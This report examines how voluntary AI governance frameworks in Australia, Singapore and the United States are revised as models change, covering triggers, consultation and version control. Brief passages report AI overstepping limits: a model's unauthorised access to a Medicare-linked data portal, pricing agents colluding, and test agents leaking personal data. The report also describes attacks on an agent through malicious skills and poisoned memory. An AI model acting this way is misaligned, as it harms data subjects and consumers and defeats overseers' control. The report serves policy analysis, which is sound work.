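# How voluntary AI governance frameworks are updated when model capabilities change quickly

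## What voluntary AI frameworks are and how they can be revised

A voluntary AI framework is a published set of practices for building or using artificial intelligence that organisations are not legally required to follow. Most of the practices are managerial, such as naming a person who answers for each AI system, working out whom the system could harm, testing it before use, telling people when they are dealing with a machine, and keeping a human able to switch it off. National agencies publish these frameworks for their country's businesses and public bodies. International bodies, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also publish them, and AI companies write their own. A company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models is called a frontier safety framework.

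Legal scholars class all of these as "soft law", meaning programmes that create substantial expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce, unlike legislation and regulation ("hard law"). In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University reported finding 634 soft law programmes on AI published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 to 2019. The public sector created 36%. According to *Soft law 2.0*, which draws on the same database, 82% of the programmes aimed to influence outsiders as well as the organisation that wrote them. The rest, such as Google's AI principles, guided only a company's own staff. The count ends before chatbots built on large language models reached the general public, so the proportions describe an earlier generation of programmes.

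### Why organisations comply

Only about 30% of those programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, such as staff training, an internal committee or checks by a third party. Organisations that comply usually do so because of pressure from outside the framework's text.

Procurement is one source of pressure to follow a voluntary framework. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), the Australian government's voluntary framework for business, says that an organisation buying an AI system should ask the supplier for proof of proper testing. If enough buyers do so, a supplier who ignores the framework loses sales. Customers exert similar but looser pressure, and the centre's first argument to businesses is that good governance helps them earn trust.

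Marchant argued in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that insurers can push companies towards soft law by refusing to cover their legal liability, and that courts can hold a company liable for damage caused by its failure to follow well-established industry principles. Such liability gives a voluntary framework some legal weight. The National AI Centre reminds businesses that Australian negligence law already requires them to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm to people to whom they owe a duty of care. A judge deciding what counts as "reasonable" could naturally look to a widely used framework.

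Another reason to adopt a voluntary framework is that legislation may follow. In September 2024 the Australian government issued a voluntary standard with ten "guardrails". Baker McKenzie's *Australia* describes a paper released alongside it that proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses. A company that adopted the voluntary set could regard the work as early preparation for the mandatory one. Nearly two years later, in July 2026, the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* reported a change of policy towards mandatory standards, with legislation expected early in 2027.

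It is uncertain how strongly any of this influences AI developers. Marchant's best example comes from stem cell research, where the top journals publish only scientists who can show that they followed the agreed standards. It is hard to name a gatekeeper with that much power over an AI company. Marchant also concedes that AI guidelines may ask companies to give up profit, for instance by not deploying ways to manipulate people, and that it is harder to get companies to agree to this than to a technical standard that benefits everyone.

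### The pacing problem

Marchant is also one of the main writers on what scholars of technology regulation call the pacing problem. He told ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". The term predates the current wave of AI, and his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* appeared in a 2011 book with the pacing problem in its subtitle. Nanotechnology was an early case. In 2021, Marchant recalled discussions fifteen years earlier in which some participants insisted on hard law, and the United States still had no law specific to the field.

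The mismatch is sharper with AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the capabilities of the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Soft law was supposed to ease this, because any organisation can start or amend a programme without waiting for a legislature. But a framework revised once a year stays the same through twelve months of new models, so the pacing problem returns on a shorter timescale.

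A framework can go out of date when the measure it relies on no longer tracks what models can do. Some governance schemes require stricter risk management for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since learned to improve a model's performance by using more computation when it answers a question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this may undermine such thresholds, since a model can become more capable without any increase in the computation used to train it.

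A text can also go out of date because it was written for a different kind of system. Under the Australian guidance, a customer who receives services and information from a chatbot should know that it is not a human specialist. This rule is sensible for a chatbot, which affects the world mostly through what people read and then do. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions over several steps, for example by using software tools. If a company gives an agent access to its email, ordering and payment systems and tells it to sort out late deliveries, the agent may cancel one order, pay a different supplier and change a delivery date in a customer's record, all without talking to anyone. The company can fully comply with the disclosure rule and still have no guidance on which accounts the agent may use, which payments need a person's approval, or how to reverse a wrong one.

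Australia's cyber security agency draws much the same distinction. In October 2026, Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* summarised the agency's view that agentic AI connects to software systems and can act without a person approving each step, unlike a chatbot that drafts an email for someone else to send. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) makes the more general point that risks now arise in tool use and organisational processes as well as in a model's outputs. The Australian guidance calls for points where humans can pause or override a system, and for risk processes that account for the differences between general-purpose and agentic AI. Neither of these measures addresses how much access an agent should have.

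How much such a gap matters depends on how many people use the new technology, and use can lag well behind capability. In a survey covering December 2025 to February 2026, 43% of small and medium-sized Australian businesses reported some adoption of AI, but the National AI Centre described agentic uses as still largely untapped among them. This is a reason to judge frameworks by their coverage lag, which is how long they take to first give specific guidance on a type of AI after it comes into wide use, rather than after its first laboratory demonstration.

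### Four forms of revision

The most familiar form of revision is a new version of the same text. The publisher keeps the title and general structure and edits the contents, as the OECD did with its AI Principles, which it adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024 after what BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* calls extensive consultations. Readers then have a single current text to cite, but reopening a text lets every party reargue passages unrelated to the reason for the revision.

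A publisher can avoid that by writing a companion framework, a separate document that extends an existing framework to a new type of AI without changing the original text. Singapore has done this, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does something similar with profiles, which apply its general framework to one technology or sector. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* supplements the agency's technical standard for AI in government, and government agencies that use AI agents should work from both. Its first criterion is that they define which actions each agent is responsible for and make a human accountable for the resulting decisions. The addendum has the form of a companion framework but isn't voluntary, because it tells government agencies what they "must" do. A companion framework can be short and fairly quick to write,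 but readers have to consult two documents and decide which one governs when they overlap.

Replacement means that the publisher retires the old text and issues one with a different structure, as Australia did in 2025. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), published on 5 September 2024, set out ten guardrails, mainly for organisations that deploy AI systems. The government intended it as a living document, meaning a framework that its publisher plans from the start to revise as things change, and announced at the time that it would later extend the practices to developers. The National AI Centre began that work in late 2024 and gathered comments into 2025. Technical experts and companies well advanced in AI valued the standard as a benchmark for their own procedures, but most businesses wanted shorter, more practical advice that they could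 adapt to their size.

The resulting Guidance for AI Adoption was published on 21 October 2025, a little over thirteen months after the earlier text. The centre condensed the ten guardrails into six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan accordingly, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. It also removed redundant language, added developers to the audience, and split the guidance into a short "Foundations" guide for beginners and a detailed implementation guide for specialists.

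Allens' *Governance doesn't stand still* (2025) says the guidance "updates (and replaces)" the standard, while the department says it "evolves" the standard and keeps the old text online under a notice about the new one. "Replaces" is more accurate, because the title, structure and number of rules all changed, and the centre moved every practice from the standard into the implementation guide, with a table matching old items to new ones. A business starting today has little reason to begin with the old standard's ten guardrails.

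In the fourth and smallest form of revision, the publisher changes only the framework's supporting material, such as templates, links, examples and explanatory pages, and not its rules. The Australian guidance has had revisions of this kind since October 2025. It is now on AI.gov.au, which the government launched in May 2026. Lab Online's *AI.gov.au launches to help safe and responsible AI use* (2026) describes the site as a "front door for AI". In late November 2026 the Australian Government's *Essential AI practices* page still offered the same two guides under that new heading, and the six practices were unchanged. The web edition of the National AI Centre's implementation guide has a rewritten introduction and a pointer to advice on cyber security in AI supply chains, which the PDF lacks. An editor can make changes like these in an afternoon, but they do not add a practice. New advice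 on agents came from other parts of government, including the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which published security guidance with international partners on 1 May, arguing that agents bring different risks from generative AI.

### What sets off a revision

A trigger is the event, date or finding that causes a publisher to begin a revision. The simplest is a fixed date, such as an annual review. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that international standards organisations set up regular reviews of their AI safety standards. With a fixed date, work can start without anyone having to notice a problem or persuade others that it is serious. However, a scheduled review can take place shortly before the technology changes and so miss the change.

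The arrival of a new type of system is a more targeted trigger for revision. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), for example, wrote its addendum on agents, announced on 4 June, so that public servants could adopt more autonomous systems safely. Whoever maintains a framework has to judge when a new type of system is different enough to need its own rules. Guidance will be late if they wait until the system is widely used, but writing it earlier means guessing how people will use the system.

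Incidents make revision more urgent than scheduled reviews do. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. After OpenAI reported this, the government commissioned a rapid review in September. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that by 10 November the government had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a regulator with power to enforce significant penalties. Frontier companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) places the decision in the context of unease about a string of hacking incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and others. The response came about five months after the breach, compared with thirteen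 months between the two voluntary texts, though this slightly overstates the government's speed because the announced safeguards are not yet law. The incident also pushed Australia beyond voluntary guidance, at least for frontier companies.

A test result can prompt action before anything has gone wrong. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidance on secure adoption of agentic artificial intelligence systems in cyber defence* (2026) records that the Australian Signals Directorate issued guidance on agents in cyber defence on 24 July 2026, after testing by OpenAI. Frontier safety frameworks apply the same idea through capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the frameworks call for stronger safeguards. The World Internet Conference recommends setting such thresholds before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. When a model reaches a threshold,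 the company may only have to apply safeguards that its framework already describes. It revises the framework when it finds that it never worked out the safeguards for that level, or that its tests can no longer show whether a model has reached it.

Political instruction can also prompt a revision, even without a technical cause. A new government or minister may want lighter rules, stricter rules or different priorities. Australia's move towards mandatory standards in July 2026 covered copyright and data centres as well as safety, which suggests a wider political programme rather than a repair to the existing guidance.

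Experience of using a framework can also prompt revision. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Supporting safer AI adoption* presents the 2025 guidance as a response to businesses that had asked for clearer and simpler advice. This explanation is accurate but incomplete. The government had already promised an extension to developers when it released the original standard, and work on the extension began within months. The promise explains why a revision happened, and the feedback explains much of the form it took. Revisions often have several triggers, and publishers tend to emphasise the most flattering one.

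### From trigger to uptake

After the trigger, a small group usually writes a draft. The group first decides how much of the framework to reopen, which largely determines which of the four forms the revision will take. Consultation follows the drafting or runs alongside it, as it did in Australia. The publisher may invite selected experts and companies to comment, or hold a public comment period, in which anyone may send views on a published draft before it is final. Consultation lengthens the process but brings in requests that the drafters may not have anticipated. Australian businesses asked for specific help with buying AI systems and with marking AI-generated content, for example by watermarks.

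Who must approve a revision depends on who owns the framework. An agency may need approval only from its director or a minister, while an international body needs its member governments to agree. A company can act as soon as its leadership agrees, which makes company frameworks the easiest to change quickly and also the easiest to weaken. People then use the publication date to measure how quickly the framework was revised.

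Uptake of a revised framework comes after publication and is harder to see. Organisations have to learn that the text has changed, compare it with their own policies, retrain staff and perhaps renegotiate contracts with suppliers. The 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey that the National AI Centre cites in its guidance, gives some idea of the gap between agreement and practice. It found that 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, while 29% had implemented the relevant practices. Among organisations with 20 to 99 employees, confidence in responsible AI had declined. A firm of that size may well have nobody responsible for tracking changes such as the replacement of ten guardrails with six practices.

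## Singapore: separate frameworks for each new type of AI

Singapore has three voluntary AI frameworks for business in force at the same time, and a company that runs an AI agent may need to read all of them. All three come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that develops and regulates the country's digital and media industries. The original framework dates from 2019 and covers what the government now calls traditional AI, meaning systems that score, classify or predict. IMDA added companion frameworks for generative AI in 2024 and for agents in January 2026. It also revises existing frameworks, and the agentic one went from version 1.0 to 1.5 in 118 days.

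### From one framework to three

The Personal Data Protection Commission, part of IMDA, published the first edition of the Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and the second in January 2020. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of a new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats the two as one text with an update. The second edition kept the four areas of the first: a company's internal governance, the degree of human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with the people the system affects. Many of its additions were practical, including examples from real companies.

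When generative AI reached the public, IMDA wrote a separate framework with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it had set up to develop AI testing tools. It has not issued a third edition of the original framework. The generative AI framework, published in 2024, covers nine areas, including incident reporting, tracing AI-generated content, and safety research. Several of these are tasks for model developers and governments, and ordinary businesses can do little about them.

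IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) again addresses ordinary businesses. It is written for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its advice falls under four "dimensions": limiting in advance what an agent can do, making particular people accountable for it, applying technical controls and tests, and giving users enough information and training to use it responsibly.

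Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced version 1.0 on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where the government had also launched the 2019 and 2020 editions. The timing of Singapore's frameworks evidently depends partly on the diplomatic calendar, as well as on the state of the technology.

### Why the 2020 text still stands

IMDA says it added a document because the old principles still hold. Transparency, accountability and fairness apply to agents as they did to earlier systems, but companies need to know what these principles mean in practice when software can change a database or make a payment. On this view, IMDA can supplement the 2020 text for agents without revising it.

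Separate frameworks also spare companies from checking updates about technology they don't use, though IMDA does not spell out this advantage. The 2020 framework has lasted in large part because it deliberately avoids tying its advice to any particular technology. The agentic framework contains many details that go out of date quickly, such as the names of protocols, the standard methods by which agents connect to tools and to each other. IMDA had to update its discussion of protocols after only four months, mainly because companies had introduced new ones for agents that buy and sell. If this material had been in the 2020 framework, every company using that framework for a simple scoring model would have had to check whether the changes applied to it.

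This arrangement makes more work for companies with more complicated systems. Suppose an insurer builds an agent to settle small claims. The agent reads the customer's letter with a language model, gets a fraud score from an older statistical model, and then pays or refuses the claim. The 2020 framework covers how to explain the fraud score to a customer, the 2024 framework covers the language model's data and security, and the agentic framework covers how much the agent may pay before a person has to approve. The insurer's team must combine the three sets of advice itself for a single product.

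The frameworks sometimes overlap. The 2020 framework describes three degrees of human involvement: a person makes the decision, a person supervises and can step in, or the system decides alone. The company chooses among them based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The agentic framework has four degrees, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes, and a longer list of risk factors. The two schemes are broadly compatible, but IMDA provides no table that matches one to the other, whereas Australia's National AI Centre provided such a table with its 2025 guidance.

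The cross-references are also uneven. IMDA explicitly builds the agentic framework on the 2020 text and links to it. It mentions its "previous model governance frameworks" but never names the 2024 one, even though the agents it has in mind run on generative models. The reading list in version 1.5 includes dozens of outside guides from consultancies, cloud companies and security groups, but not the 2024 framework. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore Governance Framework for Agentic AI Launched* (2026) does connect all three frameworks, but IMDA should do so itself.

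A thorough company will need to consult more than three documents. IMDA refers readers to an addendum on agents by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore for security controls, and to a framework by GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, for a fuller list of risks. For testing, it points to its own starter kit for applications built on language models. At the launch, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) promised in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to issue further guidelines on testing agents. The security addendum was a draft when version 1.0 came out, and IMDA was still citing it as a draft in June 2026.

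The frameworks are voluntary, but *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (Conventus Law, 2026) notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company therefore still bears the consequences if no framework covers its case.

### A public draft in 2024, a standing form in 2026

IMDA has consulted differently each time. The 2019 edition appeared as a proposal, with an invitation to use it and send feedback, and the second edition drew on that feedback. For the generative AI framework, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation published a public draft on 16 January 2024, took comments until 15 March and issued the final text on 30 May.

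Version 1.0 of the agentic framework almost certainly had no public draft. MDDI reported that IMDA had taken in feedback from government agencies and private organisations while developing it, but did not mention an open consultation, which a ministry would normally publicise. Version 1.0 also contains no reference to an earlier draft. Digital Policy Alert's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (Version 1.0)* (2026) has a timeline that begins with adoption on 22 January, though a policy tracker can miss things. The public did have an indirect chance to contribute, because the Cyber Security Agency had released its addendum on agents for public consultation, and IMDA adapted its definition of agentic systems and its diagram of an agent's parts from that draft.

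IMDA opened the framework itself to public comment after publishing it, calling for feedback and case studies (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Annex B of the framework contains the call and a link to an online form. The call has no closing date and IMDA repeated it in version 1.5, so comment is ongoing.

| Text | Published | How people could comment |
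|---|---|---|
| First edition | January 2019 | IMDA's data protection commission issued it as a proposal and invited feedback |
| Second edition | January 2020 | It drew on responses to the first edition |
| Generative AI framework | 30 May 2024 | Anyone could comment on a public draft from 16 January to 15 March |
| Agentic framework, version 1.0 | 22 January 2026 | Agencies and companies gave feedback before publication, apparently without a public draft |
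| Agentic framework, version 1.5 | 20 May 2026 | Anyone could use the online form after version 1.0 came out |

Annex B suggests questions for respondents. On the introductory chapter, IMDA asks whether the description of agents is accurate and complete enough, and whether there are other risks to include. On the framework itself, it asks whether the four dimensions are practical, whether there should be more of them, and which challenges and best practices belong under each. A critic could use the question about practicality to raise objections, but most of the others invite additions. The framework grew from 27 numbered pages to 51 between January and May.

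The call for case studies is more unusual. IMDA asked organisations to describe a real use of an agent that illustrates one of the dimensions. In version 1.0, it listed the subjects that interested it most, including how a company gives an agent an identity, decides when a person must approve an action, tests agents, and sets thresholds for alerts. IMDA promised to acknowledge contributors but did not promise to adopt what they sent.

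By May it had thirteen case studies from companies and public bodies, besides one of its own. The case studies cover approval and testing well. Dayos, a software company, sorts requests to its computer help desk into three tiers. An agent handles password resets and similar requests alone (60% of the total), needs an engineer's approval for partly reversible changes (30%), and does not touch security changes or live deployments (10%). The case studies cover monitoring less well. GovTech mentions central logging while describing its coding assistants, but no contributor explains how it chose its alert thresholds, which is probably harder to get right.

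In 2024, the generative AI framework took 135 days to go from public draft to final text. The agentic framework took 118 days to go from version 1.0 to version 1.5. In effect, version 1.0 served as a consultation draft. Companies could start working with it in January, whereas a conventional draft would have left them waiting until May. But the text they were using, though launched by a minister, had not yet been through open comment. A company that wrote its agent policy in February had to revisit it in the summer.

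### What changed in version 1.5

IMDA put a table of the main changes at the front of version 1.5 and attributed the revision to feedback from more than 60 companies. It kept the four dimensions and most of the original advice. It mainly added detail about how to carry out the advice, along with a fuller account of what can go wrong.

The largest addition to the account of risks in version 1.5 is a section on systems of several agents. Version 1.0 had only two short points on this, about errors that pass from agent to agent and agents that interact unpredictably. The new section covers "agent sprawl", in which a company loses track of the agents it has created, and conflict between agents with different goals, such as a customer service agent that offers refunds and a revenue agent that blocks them. It also covers collusion, in which pricing agents at rival companies could observe each other's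 prices and settle on higher ones without being told to. IMDA says that researchers are still studying how far such systems create new kinds of risk.

For this section IMDA cites a report on multi-agent risks by the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation that is also listed among the contributors. The report came out in mid-2025, months before version 1.0. So at least part of this revision added knowledge that already existed when IMDA first published, rather than responding to a change in the technology. If IMDA had released a public draft in late 2025, commenters might have noticed the same gap.

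IMDA also added two risk factors. It asks organisations to judge an agent by how bad a failure would be and how likely it is, and the likelihood factors now include whether an outside party provides or runs the agent and how complex the whole system is. It expanded some existing factors too. Access to sensitive data is now a greater concern if the agent keeps a memory between sessions, and an action counts as hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

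IMDA redrew its diagram of the companies responsible for an agent. Version 1.0 had a single box for "agentic AI system providers", which covered both companies that offer a platform for building agents and those that sell a finished service. Version 1.5 separates them. If an agent pays the wrong account, for example, the fault may lie in the platform's permission system or in how a software firm configured it. Baker McKenzie (2026) describes the change as differentiating the two groups' roles and responsibilities, but this overstates it, because IMDA does not list the duties of either group. Its detailed advice is still for the deploying company, which it says should settle obligations by contract and demand more information from its suppliers.

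A new passage on types of control may be the most useful addition for engineers. A company can give an agent written instructions not to use a certain tool, or it can build the system so that the agent cannot call that tool. IMDA prefers building in the restriction, especially for risky actions, because a model may fail to follow an instruction. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules. Harmful content, for example, takes many forms, and another model may be better at spotting it. Version 1.0 already recommended restricting access to tools, but it listed both instructions and hard restrictions without explaining how to choose between them.

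Small changes can spread through a complicated system, so the advice on change management recommends that a company decide in advance which events will start a review, such as a new model, a modified tool, a drop in performance or a new legal requirement. The depth of the review should depend on the risk. Rewording a prompt may need only a light check, while a new model or greater autonomy may need a full one. IMDA also added a warning that if agents take over junior staff's work, a company may have nobody who can do a critical task by hand when the agents are unavailable.

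The table of main changes omits some changes, such as the much stricter advice on agent identity in version 1.5. In January IMDA wrote that an agent's identity "may need to be tied" to a person, a department or a supervising agent. In May it changed this to "should be tied". It also added that the identity should be cryptographically verifiable, that a central system should issue and track all such identities, and that permissions should normally expire. A compliance officer who relied on the table would have missed these changes, which are expensive to implement.

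### How one recommendation changed

The effect of the feedback is clearest in IMDA's advice on checking the human supervisors. This advice addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. If someone approves an agent's actions all day and nearly all of them are fine, they may stop reading the requests.

In version 1.0, IMDA dealt with this in two bullet points. One recommended training people to recognise common failures. The other recommended regularly "auditing the effectiveness of human oversight" but did not explain how.

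Version 1.5 keeps those words and adds things to measure. One is the override rate, which is how often people reject or modify what the agent proposes. IMDA says "a low rate may signal rubber-stamping behaviours". Another is response time, since very quick approvals may be a sign of bias or fatigue. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. It recommends requiring a written justification before a person approves or rejects a high-risk action, and blocking an action by default if nobody is available to approve it.

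A manager can act on this, but the measures are harder to interpret than they look. Suppose a reviewer sees 500 requests in a week and rejects two. The override rate is 0.4% whether the agent made only two mistakes and the reviewer caught both, or the agent was wrong 5% of the time and the reviewer missed at least 23 of its 25 mistakes. To distinguish these cases, the company needs an independent estimate of the agent's error rate, which it could get by having someone else carefully recheck a sample. Dayos does something similar for its automated tier, where a reviewer audits a selection of the agent's actions every two weeks. IMDA does not connect such audits to the override rate, and it gives no figure for what counts as a low rate or a short review time. It may be too early to set one, since a reasonable rate for password resets would be alarming for payments.

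So the revision turned a goal into a procedure, though an incomplete one.

### The June update

On 5 June 2026, sixteen days after publishing version 1.5, IMDA replaced the file. The new cover is marked "Updated 5 June 2026", but the version number is the same. IMDA added a two-page case study from the pharmaceutical company MSD, listed MSD in the table of changes, and altered a link to another document. The recommendations are the same as in May.

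MSD's case study describes how the company sorts its agents into five levels of independence and reviews the higher levels more heavily. MSD is also installing software that enforces its policies while agents run, and it will not enable the highest levels until that software is in place. By default, it confines agents built into other companies' products to those products, because nobody has fully tested what happens when they act across several systems. MSD was already on the list of contributors in May, so its case study had probably just missed the deadline.

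IMDA gives the date of the update but does not record what changed. The table at the front still presents everything as new since version 1.0, with MSD's name inserted between two others. A reader of the May file could find the difference only by comparing it with the June file. The extra pages also moved everything after them, so the advice on override rates is on page 28 of the May file and page 30 of the June file, though both are labelled version 1.5. This will not harm any company, but IMDA recommends version control to anyone who runs agents, and it would have met its own standard by calling the June file version 1.5.1 and adding one line of explanation.

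### OpenClaw

In May 2026 IMDA also published a case study of a single product, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works as a personal assistant. People give it instructions through chat services such as Telegram and Slack, and it can compile research, answer customers or debug code. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It became very popular in late January 2026, within days of the launch of version 1.0.

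OpenClaw was a good test of the framework because it combined most of the dangers that IMDA had just described. According to IMDA, it launched with limited security controls and permissive default settings. Outsiders write its add-on "skills", which may contain malicious code, and an attacker can plant false information in its memory. IMDA drew on the experience of GovTech, the Cyber Security Agency, and companies including Grab and Microsoft that had experimented with OpenClaw.

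The advice follows the four dimensions. Companies should keep an unmodified OpenClaw away from critical systems and financial transactions, and off computers that hold sensitive data. They should use several agents with narrow tasks instead of one with access to everything. They should build human approval requirements into the system rather than rely on written instructions, which an agent may "forget". Before relying on these restrictions, they should test them by attempting forbidden actions. They should also train staff, since any employee can install the program.

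The case study came out about six months after OpenClaw's release and three to four months after OpenClaw became popular, which was fast for a government publisher. IMDA could move that quickly because the general advice on permissions and approvals already existed and only had to be applied to one product's settings. A case study can also go out of date without affecting the wider framework, which is useful when the software changes weekly.

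Three months is still a long delay for a product that spread in days. Many people had installed OpenClaw well before May, and the typical early user was an individual, while IMDA's framework is for organisations. A careful company could have learned most of what it needed from version 1.0 in January. The case study was more useful to companies that had not realised version 1.0 applied to OpenClaw, or that wanted an official document to show to an employee who was keen to use it.

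### Who took part

The acknowledgements in version 1.5 name 62 contributors under "Industry" and eight government agencies. The industry list includes Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Tencent and Alibaba Cloud, as well as banks, consultancies and many small firms that sell AI agents or tools for controlling them. It also includes a few organisations that are not companies, such as the Gradient Institute, the Singapore Computer Society and Interpol's Singapore office. No trade union, consumer association or university is listed, and neither is OpenAI or Anthropic, although IMDA cites both companies' technical guides.

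IMDA's form was open to everyone, but a form attached to a technical document mostly attracts people whose job is to read such documents, and the call for case studies is explicitly for organisations that deploy agents. Contributors also get their name in a government publication next to a description of their product. Some of their claims may well be true but have little to do with governance. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, and Cyber Sierra, which automates security questionnaires, reports that a task that took more than 100 hours now takes 15 minutes.

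This kind of consultation works well for finding advice that is too vague to follow. Companies that run agents know that reviewers get tired, suppliers reveal too little, and a small change in one agent can break another. Version 1.5 covers all three problems. Government agencies also contributed as users. GovTech gave its staff coding agents in October 2025, three months before version 1.0, and at first barred the agents from connecting to outside tools. GovTech, Google, IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency also tested agents that operate a computer as a person would. Version 1.5 reports that when these agents filled in applications for social assistance, they included unnecessary personal details in a significant number of trials.

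It came from a test, however. None of the case studies describes an agent that harmed someone in live use, and companies have good reason not to volunteer one. The consultation is also likely to miss the people affected by agents' decisions. X0PA, a recruitment software company, explains how its agents rank job applicants and how recruiters can overrule them. An applicant might want to know how to challenge a ranking, or whether the recruiter ever looked at it. IMDA recommends giving users a human contact if they are unhappy with a decision, but none of its case studies describes someone using one. The Competition and Consumer Commission was among the eight agencies and could partly represent consumers. It is less clear who represented employees, even though the framework warns that agents may erode their skills.

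Version 1.5 also doesn't show who asked for which change, or what IMDA turned down. Readers can't tell whether, for example, several companies objected that central tracking of agent identities was too expensive, or a lone critic argued that some uses of agents should be off limits. IMDA could easily fix this by publishing the submissions, or even a two-page summary of them.

Published comment on the framework from interested parties offers little independent assessment. Baker McKenzie summarises the changes and advises companies to check their controls against them, but doesn't question any of the changes. In the launch statement, MDDI quotes April Chin of Resaro, who says the framework "fills a critical gap" and lays foundations for "AI agent assurance". Resaro sells assurance, meaning independent testing of AI systems, and is one of the 62 contributors.

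IMDA defends its approach as fast and balanced. It calls the framework a living document in a fast-developing field, and the ministry says Singapore's policy sets guardrails while leaving room for innovation. The record since January supports the claim about speed, but balance is harder to judge because almost everyone who commented deploys or sells agents.

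## United States: the NIST risk management framework

The United States has revised its main voluntary AI framework far more slowly than Singapore has revised its own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and released the first draft of a new version on 9 December 2026. In the meantime, NIST added a profile on generative AI, and the White House gave it two instructions about wording. NIST is a scientific agency in the Department of Commerce that sets measurement standards and writes technical guidance but cannot regulate AI companies. It consults more openly than Singapore's IMDA because it usually publishes a draft before the final text and posts the comments it receives.

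### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, giving NIST two years to write it and asking for periodic updates. *NIST Releases AI Risk Management Framework, Expected to Be a Critical Tool*, a law firm's commentary on Wiley Connect, likened the framework to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an older voluntary guide to managing computer security.

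NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose a hospital buys software that predicts which patients will become dangerously ill overnight. Under Govern, the hospital decides who is responsible for the software, who may change its settings, and how nurses report a bad prediction. Under Map, it works out what the software is for and whom it could harm, such as patients with conditions that were rare in the training data. Under Measure, it tests how many deteriorating patients the software misses, whether it misses more of them in one group than in another, and whether an update has changed the results. Under Manage, it responds to the findings by fixing the software, limiting its use, accepting the remaining risk or switching it off. Govern applies to the whole organisation,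 while the hospital would repeat the other three functions for each system.

The functions are divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short description of something a well-run organisation would have in place. One subcategory under Manage calls for a way to deactivate a system that does not perform as intended, and for people who know they are responsible for doing so. NIST does not specify how badly the system must perform before they step in. It lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, the amount of risk the organisation will bear in pursuit of its aims, and tells organisations to follow existing rules where their industry has them.

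### A text for any technology

NIST designed the framework to be "non-sector-specific" and "use-case agnostic" because one text had to serve banks, hospitals, software companies and government offices. The framework defines an AI system as one that operates with varying levels of autonomy and generates outputs "such as predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition covers both a program that scores loan applications and an agent that orders spare parts.

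This breadth soon proved useful. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight weeks before NIST published the framework. The text was well advanced by then, as NIST had released a second draft for comment in August (Edwards, 2022, *NIST Solicits Comments on Draft AI Risk Management Framework, Playbook*). But none of the four functions depends on a particular kind of model, so the arrival of chatbots did not make them wrong. Singapore's 2020 text has lasted for much the same reason.

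The drawback is that the framework gives little help with any one technology. A company that runs an agent could work through all four functions and, as with the Australian guidance, still not know how much access to give it. NIST also acknowledges that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, so much of the work under the Measure function begins with the organisation choosing its own tests.

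### What NIST promised about updates

NIST called the framework a living document and said it would review the text regularly. It expected to hold a review with formal input from the AI community no later than 2028. A major revision would change the first number of the version (from 1.0 to 2.0), and a minor one would change the second (from 1.0 to 1.1). NIST would record the date and a description of every change in a table. It also planned to update the Playbook, an online companion that suggests ways to carry out each subcategory, frequently, and promised to consider comments on it twice a year. Under these rules, IMDA would have had to change the version number and record what was new when it replaced a file in June 2026.

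NIST never issued a version 1.1. It put new material in separate documents and did not change the main text until it drafted version 2.0. Five years is a sensible interval for reviewing a text with so little technical detail, provided that something else supplies the detail, since companies went from experimenting with chatbots to running agents in less than five years.

In its roadmap for the framework, NIST also planned to measure how well the framework works and to use the findings in later revisions. Such measurements would be more informative than asking people to comment on a draft, because they could show whether organisations that follow the framework have fewer failures. NIST warned in the roadmap that its part in such projects would depend partly on resources.

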